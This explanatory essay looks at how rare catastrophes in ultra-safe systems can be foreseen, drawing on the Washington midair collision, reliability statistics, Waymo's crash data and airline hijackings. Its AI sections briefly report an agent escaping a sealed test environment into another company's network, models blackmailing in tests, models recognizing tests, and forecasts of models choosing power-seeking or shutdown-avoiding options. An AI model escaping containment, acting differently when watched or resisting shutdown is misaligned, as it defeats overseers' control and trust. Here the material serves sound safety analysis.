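In a dangerous system, a single broken part or bad mistake often causes an accident, so investigators can find the cause and engineers can remove it. An ultra-safe system has few such causes left, and its accidents come from unusual combinations of ordinary events that would do little harm alone. Even if staff report every ordinary event, the reports may not show which combination will be fatal. Twenty kinds of minor fault, for example, can combine in groups of four in 4,845 ways. Each report is therefore less useful for predicting the next accident than it was when accidents were common.

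Managers may respond with more rules, checks and reporting, because these worked before. Amalberti thought that by this stage such measures would achieve little and could make things worse. Staff may work around conflicting rules or lose practice at handling surprises, and serious warnings can get lost among trivial ones. In 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively.

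A good safety record can also make people complacent. Norway often goes a year without a railway passenger death. Elvik, who examined Amalberti's argument there, asks whether managers of such a safe system lose interest in making it safer.

In *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, Amalberti (2016) put scheduled flights, nuclear power and European railways at the safe end of a chart and marked a limit that no system had passed. But by Barnett and Reig Torra's count, flying was about five times as safe in 2018–2022 as in 1998–2007, so aviation had not reached any such limit in 2001. The Washington collision more directly tests Amalberti's separate claim that the remaining accidents are combinations that reports cannot predict.

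### Seventy-five feet

Homendy (2026) gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Helicopters flying past the airport used Route 4, which followed the east bank of the Potomac River and crossed beneath the path of airliners landing on runway 33. A helicopter over the riverbank at the route's 200-foot ceiling would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew farther out over the water. The FAA had not designed the route to separate helicopters from airliners, but several Army pilots believed that staying under the ceiling would keep them clear.

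Helicopter pilots could not be sure of staying under the ceiling. The helicopter's altimeter, which relied on air pressure, had several small errors, each within its permitted limits, that together probably made it read about 100 feet too low. Army and FAA standards also let a pilot stray up to 100 feet from the intended altitude. Either amount was larger than the gap between the aircraft. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route flew above the ceiling at some point. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

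The system relied on pilots to see and avoid each other, a practice called visual separation, which failed that night in a few small steps.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | The controller asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and they agreed. |
| About 2 minutes | The controller told the helicopter about an airliner "circling" to runway 33, but poor reception cut out that word. The helicopter's instructor said he could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. |
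| About 20 seconds | The controller asked whether the helicopter had the airliner in sight. A warning of nearby traffic sounded in the airliner. |
| About 17 seconds | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. |
| About 1 second | The airliner's pilots reacted to the helicopter. |

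When the instructor said he could see the correct airliner, five were approaching from the south, and each looked like a point of light from the helicopter. He probably picked the wrong one. Only 5–7% of arrivals from that direction landed on runway 33, so he had little reason to look to his left, where the correct one was.

Other protections also failed for ordinary reasons. The controller was handling 12 aircraft, including both helicopters and airplanes. A conflict alarm sounded in the tower, but researchers estimate that 81–87% of such alarms are a nuisance. The airliner's collision-avoidance system can issue instructions to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed them below 900 feet because too many would be false near a runway.

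Much of this fits Amalberti's description. Both crews were qualified and rested, the aircraft were properly maintained, and the tower had enough staff to separate the two jobs. The controller should have sent both crews an urgent safety alert, but failing to do so was a busy person's mistake rather than a gross breakdown.

### Thousands of close passes

The collision fits the theory less well in another respect, because several sets of records had pointed to the danger.

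| Record | Period | Close encounters between helicopters and airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports |
| Automated monitoring, within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| The closest of these, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Radar records for Routes 1 and 4, within 1,000 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
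| The closest of these, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

The figure of 15,214 close passes became famous after the NTSB announced it in March 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the airport had 944,179 commercial operations in the period it covers, or one close pass for every 62 operations. AVweb's *NTSB Issues ‘Urgent’ Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* defined a close pass as one within the horizontal distance "and/or" the vertical one. The final analysis gives an average of 390 a month within both distances, or 15,210 over 39 months, so "and" must be right.

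Most of these passes were not near collisions. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so pilots who could see each other were allowed to fly that close. The 85 closest passes, about one every two weeks, are more alarming. The NTSB's monthly averages for the radar counts, 65.6 and 5.6, imply 62 months of data, although the dates span 86. Over all 86 months, the averages would be about 47 and 4, still far too many for a busy passenger airport.

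After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because hotspots were for traffic on the ground. The FAA could not show that it had carried out the yearly route reviews that its own rules required.

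Officials also made little use of the data. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system flagged 874 events around the airport for review. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, because they looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew above the altitude limit.

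Every safe pass also made visual separation seem more dependable. The investigators describe this as normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of practices that depart from the rules. Her best-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA kept launching despite earlier damage to its seals.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The radar data showed clusters of close encounters in several places around the airport, and nobody could have known which would produce a collision. But moving the route would have prevented any collision that depended on a 75-foot gap, so the FAA did not need to predict the exact combination of a blocked radio call, a misreading altimeter and a late change of runway. Reports of ordinary events can show where the margin is too small, even if Amalberti is right that they cannot forecast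 a particular accident.

### Fifty recommendations

The NTSB blamed the collision mainly on the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 for the FAA and eight for the Army.

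On March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the FAA fixed the most obvious fault by removing the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts, a change controllers had been requesting for years. But the area around the airport was still dangerous. On May 1, a Black Hawk heading for the Pentagon came within 0.4 miles and 200 feet of another airliner, according to FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*.

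A longer dispute concerned equipment called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives the positions of other aircraft. American rules have required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, with an exemption for sensitive government flights, but have never required ADS-B In. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not pursue further requirements for the time being.

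In the NTSB's simulation, ADS-B In warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and gave the helicopter's direction and distance. In the actual accident, the crew heard the warning "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators that the accident would not have happened with this equipment. The board was more cautious in its formal finding, which states that the crew could have acted earlier.

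Cost was the main objection in the House of Representatives, especially for owners of small aircraft. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* (2026) reports Homendy's reply that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400 and that equipping an airliner costs about $50,000. Portable receivers have limits, however. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have shown the airliner 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots rarely looked at the tablets during low flights and could not hear the alarms over the noise.

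The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill requiring ADS-B In, in December 2025. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for it, one vote short of the two thirds it needed under fast-track rules (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The Pentagon had just withdrawn its support, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB's board members refused to support it as first written and set out their objections in a letter (Homendy, Graham and colleagues, 2026). After a revision that satisfied the NTSB, the House passed the bill 396 to 10 in April, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026).

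In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*, AVweb). One concerned ADS-B In. The FAA had not said whether it would write the rule, although one of its senior officials had supported the idea at the NTSB's hearing a year earlier.

On December 7, 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a final bill. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft already required to have ADS-B Out would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The military would lose its exemption from broadcasting on routine and proficiency flights, and the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide. Congress still has to pass the bill and the president has to sign it. The 2031 deadline would fall 23 years after the NTSB first asked for the equipment.

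The fifth condition, that someone makes the fix happen, was not met here. The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to act, and when the FAA's own routes and rules are the problem, Congress may be the only body that can compel it.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether good management can prevent such accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. He was most worried about systems with two properties:

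- Interactive complexity: parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand.
- Tight coupling: one failure quickly causes the next, as with an anesthetized patient on a ventilator.

Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are common. He doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each adds connections that can fail in new ways. *Errors and Failures* (Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues, 2010) describes French research from the late 1970s onward that also traced major accidents to growing complexity.

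Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, including Navy aircraft carriers, a nuclear plant and the FAA's air traffic control system. These high-reliability organizations trained constantly, kept backups and treated small failures as signs of larger trouble. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop flight operations on a carrier's deck.

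Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. An alarm meant to protect the weapons had nearly sent them into the air, much as Perrow's theory would predict. Sagan thought the evidence favored Perrow, although no American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident.

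The disagreement is hard to settle because a long safe record fits both theories. Perrow's theory does not predict when an accident will happen, and the Berkeley researchers chose to study organizations that had not yet had one.

The Washington collision supports parts of both Perrow's account and the Berkeley researchers'. The blocked instruction, the late runway change and the suppressed climb order interacted within seconds, as Perrow would expect. But the danger could be understood beforehand, because the controllers had identified where a collision was likely. In a high-reliability organization, their knowledge should have carried more weight than their rank. The collision suggests that an organization can lose the habits that made it reliable while its accident record still looks good, though it does not prove that the Berkeley researchers misjudged air traffic control decades earlier.

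### When small incidents predict large ones

Safety managers have often assumed that preventing small accidents will also prevent large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If all three had the same causes, preventing the harmless accidents would reduce the major injuries too.

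Workplace injuries and major accidents often have different causes. When the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, killing 11 people, company executives were visiting the rig partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that made a worker miss work. Handrails and hard hats help prevent such injuries, but they don't keep gas in a well. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020), who helped write major reports on that disaster and others, calls workplace safety and the safety of engineered systems almost totally different fields.

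Incident totals can mislead in aviation as well. Barnett and a colleague, Alexander Wang, found in 2000 that U.S. airlines with more nonfatal incidents had no higher risk of passenger deaths and, if anything, a lower one. Safer airlines may have reported more of their incidents.

But some near misses are excellent warnings. United's near miss before the TWA crash and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island each unfolded the same way as the later accident until luck or a quick correction stopped it.

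It therefore helps to ask what prevented a small incident from becoming a disaster. A worker's trip on a stair could not plausibly have caused a blowout, but a helicopter passing 150 feet below an airliner could have killed everyone on board if its altitude had been slightly different. An organization that counts both in one total loses the most important information, which is how many of its incidents could easily have become disasters.

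### Which AI failures are warnings

AI has had many small failures and no catastrophe. That record does not make it ultra-safe in Amalberti's sense, because it is short and developers have not shown that catastrophic failures are rare. Developers of driverless cars have had to ask how much experience it would take to show this. Most AI failures are still common enough for developers to learn a great deal from each kind. Catastrophes are a harder problem, because developers must decide which small failures are warnings without ever having seen a catastrophe.

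A small failure is most informative when the system has already taken several of the steps that a catastrophe would require. In 2026, an agent escaped a sealed test environment and entered another company's network, which showed that the barriers around it could fail. If the harm stayed small only because the agent pursued no further goal, or because an engineer happened to notice, a similar escape by a more capable agent could be much worse. The escape is also a stronger warning if later models will share its cause, such as a training method that rewards finishing a task by any means.

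Failures caused by a lack of ability are a poorer guide. A chatbot that invents a legal citation or miscounts a column of figures will probably do so less often as models improve. A catastrophe might instead come from a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong aim. A developer who counted all failures together could see the total fall while the danger grew, as the rig's injury record improved before the blowout.

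Fixing small failures can also hide the cause they share with a larger one, as Anthropic found after training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test. A related difficulty is that some models can recognize a test. A faulty altimeter gives the same wrong reading whether or not an inspector is present, but such a model's record may show only how it acts when it expects to be watched.

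Some catastrophes may not be preceded by smaller accidents that people could learn from. Agents from several companies might respond to one another within seconds and cause damage that none of them would cause alone. Each developer's logs could look normal, and testing one agent at a time would not reveal the problem. Perrow's theory is most worrying here, because adding AI monitors could create more unexpected interactions. Simple barriers, such as a limit on how many transactions an agent can make in a minute, would slow a chain of failures even if nobody had foreseen how it would start.

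AI developers could borrow some habits from high-reliability organizations, such as letting any engineer halt a test. But they would start from a weaker position, because aircraft carrier crews and nuclear operators work with machinery that changes slowly and that engineers understand well, while AI developers often replace a model before they can explain why it failed.

After the Washington collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and tell everyone involved soon after each one. AI developers could do something similar for their agents' escapes and attempted escapes. They could also decide beforehand how many would stop a test, and give that decision to someone who is not responsible for the product's release date. The FAA had no such threshold at Reagan National, so 85 very close passes in 39 months did not require anyone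 to move the route.

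## Driverless cars and how much experience proves safety

A system that has never had a serious accident may be safe, or it may not have run long enough to have one. The sixth condition is having enough comparable experience to tell the difference. Among AI systems, the driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, probably come closest to meeting it. Their task changes little from day to day, and people have driven the same streets for decades.

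### The rule of three

Suppose that every flight has the same small chance, p, of a fatal accident, and that the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a fatal accident is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a long safe run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the run less than 5% likely, so the highest value they still allow is the solution of:

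(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in n. After 1,000 safe flights, for example, the true rate could still be one fatal accident in 333 flights, which passengers would not accept.

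The rule also shows how much experience a claim requires. Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, according to IATA. Showing that an accident rate is no worse than this takes about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. The world's airlines would make that many flights in about five months at 2025 traffic levels, but a new type of aircraft making 1,000 flights a day would need 46 years.

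Even a system that is safe enough may fail this test. A system that exactly met the target would average three fatal accidents in 17 million flights and have only a 5% chance of none. A system ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Testing can continue after an accident, but it then requires more flights, because the 3 in the rule rises to about 4.7 after one accident and 6.3 after two.

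### What testing can show about software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control airliners. Critical aircraft systems were commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this was not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

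In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

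Fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so fixing each later one improves reliability less. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can be confident that it has not only after running the program for a long time again.

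Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program has run for t hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the odds of it running another t hours without failure are only even. Someone would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion.

Engineers get around this limit in hardware by installing three parts and letting two outvote a faulty one. Butler and Finelli considered doing the same with three programs written by separate teams. If each program failed once in a million runs, and they failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their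 failures were independent. If a shared fault made two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Both papers rejected the claim that a test had shown software to be very reliable before it went into use. Most of the confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or a long series of small changes to a trusted one. Neither paper claimed that very reliable software was impossible. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990.

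### Waymo's 271 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher, but only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show the same for injuries. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

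A small improvement would take much longer to prove. If driverless cars' death rate were 20% below human drivers', they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly" because a company could use many more cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Waymo's mileage partly supports him. By the end of June 2026, the company had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, about 51 million of them in the previous three months.

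Waymo publishes the percentage by which its crash rates are lower than those of human drivers on similar streets, and the number of crashes that difference represents. The approximate counts below are calculated from those figures. The 95% confidence intervals are exact limits for counts of rare events, calculated as if the human rate were known.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
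|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

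Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it must report its crashes to the federal government, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injuries, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow. It also compares new, well-equipped cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this last problem by comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

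The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes deaths that a driver could not have prevented. After one death the required distance is about 435 million miles, and after two it is about 578 million. Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result.

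If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, roughly as much as they have cut injuries, they would have about an 87% chance of passing the test at 578 million miles. At the pace of spring 2026, they would reach that mileage around the end of 2027. There is also indirect evidence from Waymo's simulations of its software in past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than miles on the road, but it makes a lower death rate more plausible.

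Crash totals can also miss dangerous behavior. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The remedy was a software update. No matter how often cars pass stopped school buses, the crash totals don't rise unless a car hits someone.

Each software update makes the cars on the road slightly different from the ones that built up the safety record. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few for each. Years of good results could therefore hide a fault in the latest release. The company reviews each release before using it and treats the crash data as a later check on those reviews. In July 2026, it was also preparing to go driverless in four more cities and testing a new model of car.

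Lorenzo Strigini, whose reply Jones quoted, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change. He still finds the calculation useful because it exposes claims of great safety that rest on too little evidence. He thinks it is better to ask how much the driving adds to whatever confidence people already had in the car.

Waymo could collect its evidence only by putting cars on the road before anyone had proved them safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that people might be unable to measure driverless cars' safety accurately until a great many were in use. Cities could tolerate unproven cars on their roads because a bad crash would harm only a few people and the company could then stop the fleet.

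### What counts as one trial

For Waymo, a mile is a reasonable unit of exposure. For a frontier model, one trial could be a reply, a conversation, a completed task or a day of work by an agent. The choice affects how safe the model looks. If an agent takes 1,000 actions to finish a task, its failure rate per action will be about a thousandth of its failure rate per task. Whatever the unit, frontier models fit the rule's assumptions much less well than cars do.

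| What the calculation needs | Waymo's cars | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Similar trials | Miles of city driving | Anything from a recipe to a week of programming |
| A stable system | Regular software updates | A new model within months |
| Independent failures | Mostly separate crashes | One flaw in every copy |
| The same behavior in tests and in use | No known sign that the cars detect tests | Some models can recognize a test |
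| A known limit on each loss | Usually a few people | No known ceiling |

Replacing AI models frequently makes it much harder to prove their safety from experience. Suppose a model performs 100,000 risky tasks a day for six months without a serious failure. Its developer could then be 95% confident that the rate of serious failures was below about one in 6 million tasks. If the developer then replaced the model, the count would restart at zero, and the old record would help only to the extent that the two models were alike.

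Ten thousand copies of a model gather experience 10,000 times as fast as one, as in Butler and Finelli's calculation. But if a flaw appears only in circumstances that no copy has met yet, such as a new kind of malicious message, thousands of copies might fail on the same day when those circumstances arise. Using a second copy to check the first may not help, because it could have the same flaw. Even models from different companies might share flaws, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did, especially if the companies trained them on similar data.

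The rule of three also limits only how often failures happen, not how bad they are. An airline can estimate expected deaths by multiplying the chance of a crash by the few hundred people on board, but an AI developer cannot do this for a failure whose harm has no known limit. The record is no guide to the risk of an irretrievable failure, one that allows no correction or second attempt, because the count of such failures is zero until the first one happens.

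### A billion harmless chats

Even a large safety record may prove little. If a hypothetical chatbot has held a billion conversations without causing a catastrophe, its developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below three per billion conversations. But if people hold a billion conversations with it every day, that record covers only one day, and the developer cannot rule out three catastrophes the next day.

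The developer then connects the same model to customers' email and bank accounts and lets it work for hours without supervision. The model had no opportunity to empty an account during the chats, so they count as zero relevant trials and do not rule out any rate of such failures. After 1,000 of the new tasks without a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 333. If customers then gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day, it could still have 300 serious failures a day.

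The chats are some evidence of safety, because they show that the model usually understands what people want and refuses many harmful requests. How much they should count depends on how similar chatting is to acting, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure this similarity for software. They were unsure whether even an automatic landing system was similar enough to a flight control system. Anthropic's models are a reason for caution, since safety training based on ordinary chats did not prevent misbehavior when the models acted as agents.

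A developer's record with earlier models has the same weakness. If a method has produced n acceptable systems in n attempts, and there is no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next system will be acceptable at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one will not be safe. Even this assumes that the next model is no harder to make safe than the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is more capable.

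Strigini and his colleagues have since tried to account for changes in a car or in how people use it. He reports that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe period still depends heavily on how much confidence there was before it.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Developers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing, whereas an ordinary safety test records only whether it misbehaved. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely a model was to misbehave in response to each query. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability. A model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas might still explain it once in 10,000 attempts at the same question. The probability varies greatly with the query's wording.

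Their method has four steps.

1. Collect several hundred queries of the same kind, such as different requests for the same dangerous instructions.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible words or by asking the same question many times.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
4. Work out how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend to a much larger number.

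The researchers assume that the trend follows a power law. If p is the highest probability among n queries, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, −log p halves each time.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

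If the developer asked each of the 1,000 test queries once, the model would almost certainly refuse every time. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below one in 333. The forecast, however, is that wider use will probably turn up a query that gets past the model's refusal one time in ten. The forecast is similar to the radar records from Washington, which showed how close helicopters had come to airliners before any of them collided.

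Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from a small sample and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This matters because an underestimate could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model.

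The researchers also looked for misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast how often the instructions would lead it to choose the bad option, using only samples in which it had never done so. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. Even with an error as large as 11, a forecast can help a developer decide whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week of use or almost never. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reliably predict what it would do as an agent with real tools.

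The largest forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas people send popular models billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale, but checking it directly would be too expensive. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation in 1993 because they saw little reason to believe that a statistical model that works for moderately rare failures will also work for extremely rare ones.

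The method also assumes that queries in deployment will be of the same kind as those in the test, so it cannot forecast what a model will do with new abilities. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts during deployment, which would let a developer notice a rising risk and act before the first failure. This would work best for ordinary users, whose requests change gradually. The researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt their queries after studying a model's refusals.

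## Hijackers, who adapt to the last fix

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners between 1968 and 1972, but only one in 1973, the year airlines began searching every passenger. This looks like another case of aviation finding and correcting the cause of a problem, but it also tests the seventh condition, that the cause does not adapt to the fix. A hijacker, unlike a crack in metal, can read about a new security measure and plan around it.

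### Free flights to Havana

The first person to hijack an American airliner diverted a flight from Miami to Cuba on May 1, 1961. The economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted the attempts that followed, including failed ones. His count ends in September 1976, and the yearly averages below account for the partial year.

| Period | American airliners | Average per year | Airliners of other countries | Average per year |
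|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 24.8 | 174 | 34.8 |
| 1973–1976 | 11 | 2.9 | 56 | 14.9 |

In 1969, the worst year, 96% of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. Crews usually took them there, since a detour to Havana took a few hours and a fight in the cabin might kill everyone. By 1968 airliners carried charts of the Caribbean whatever their destination, according to Reason's *Skyjackings Like the Egypt Air Takeover Tuesday Were Once Common*, and Cuba charged airlines an average of $7,500 to return an aircraft.

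The FAA set up a task force in February 1969. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), airlines had enough political influence to block anything that inconvenienced their customers, so the task force needed a method most travelers would not notice. John Dailey, the FAA's chief psychologist, studied more than 70 past hijackings and recorded how the hijackers dressed, where they lived and when they traveled.

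Dailey learned from earlier cases much as an accident investigator would. The resulting profile had about a dozen characteristics, such as paying cash for a one-way ticket, and from 1970 the major airlines checked passengers who matched it for weapons. The FAA and the airlines tried to keep the profile secret, because a hijacker who knew it could avoid matching it, for example by buying a return ticket. By contrast, a warning about a confusing approach chart works better the more pilots read it.

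Hijackers changed their plans too. As news spread of how Cuba treated them, the share heading there fell to 73% in 1970, 64% in 1971 and 25% in 1972. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted from a Boeing 727, and nobody has ever found him. Seventeen others tried to copy him and all failed. A change to the 727 and the DC-9 kept their rear doors shut in flight, so a hijacker would have had to jump from a forward door and would probably have hit the plane.

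Hijackers also learned from each other through the news. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes Robert Holden's earlier study of American hijackings. He estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings had no such effect. In 1974, United's warning about the approach to Dulles had not reached TWA after about the same length of time.

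### What the searches achieved

From January 5, 1973, American airlines had to search all passengers and their carry-on bags for weapons. In February the United States and Cuba agreed that each would punish hijackers or send them back. The authorities caught only 15% of 1968's hijackers and 60% of 1972's within a year of the crime, but they caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976.

To separate the effect of these measures from that of a passing fashion for hijacking, Landes used the pattern before 1973 to estimate how many hijackings there would have been without the searches and with no further rise in the chance of capture. He estimated 41 to 60 more by September 1976, on top of the 11 that occurred. (His summary gives 67 as the upper figure, but his totals and cost estimates imply 60.) Hijackings of other countries' airliners also fell, which suggests that fashion or foreign security measures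 played some part. But they fell by about 57% a year on average, compared with 88% for American airliners.

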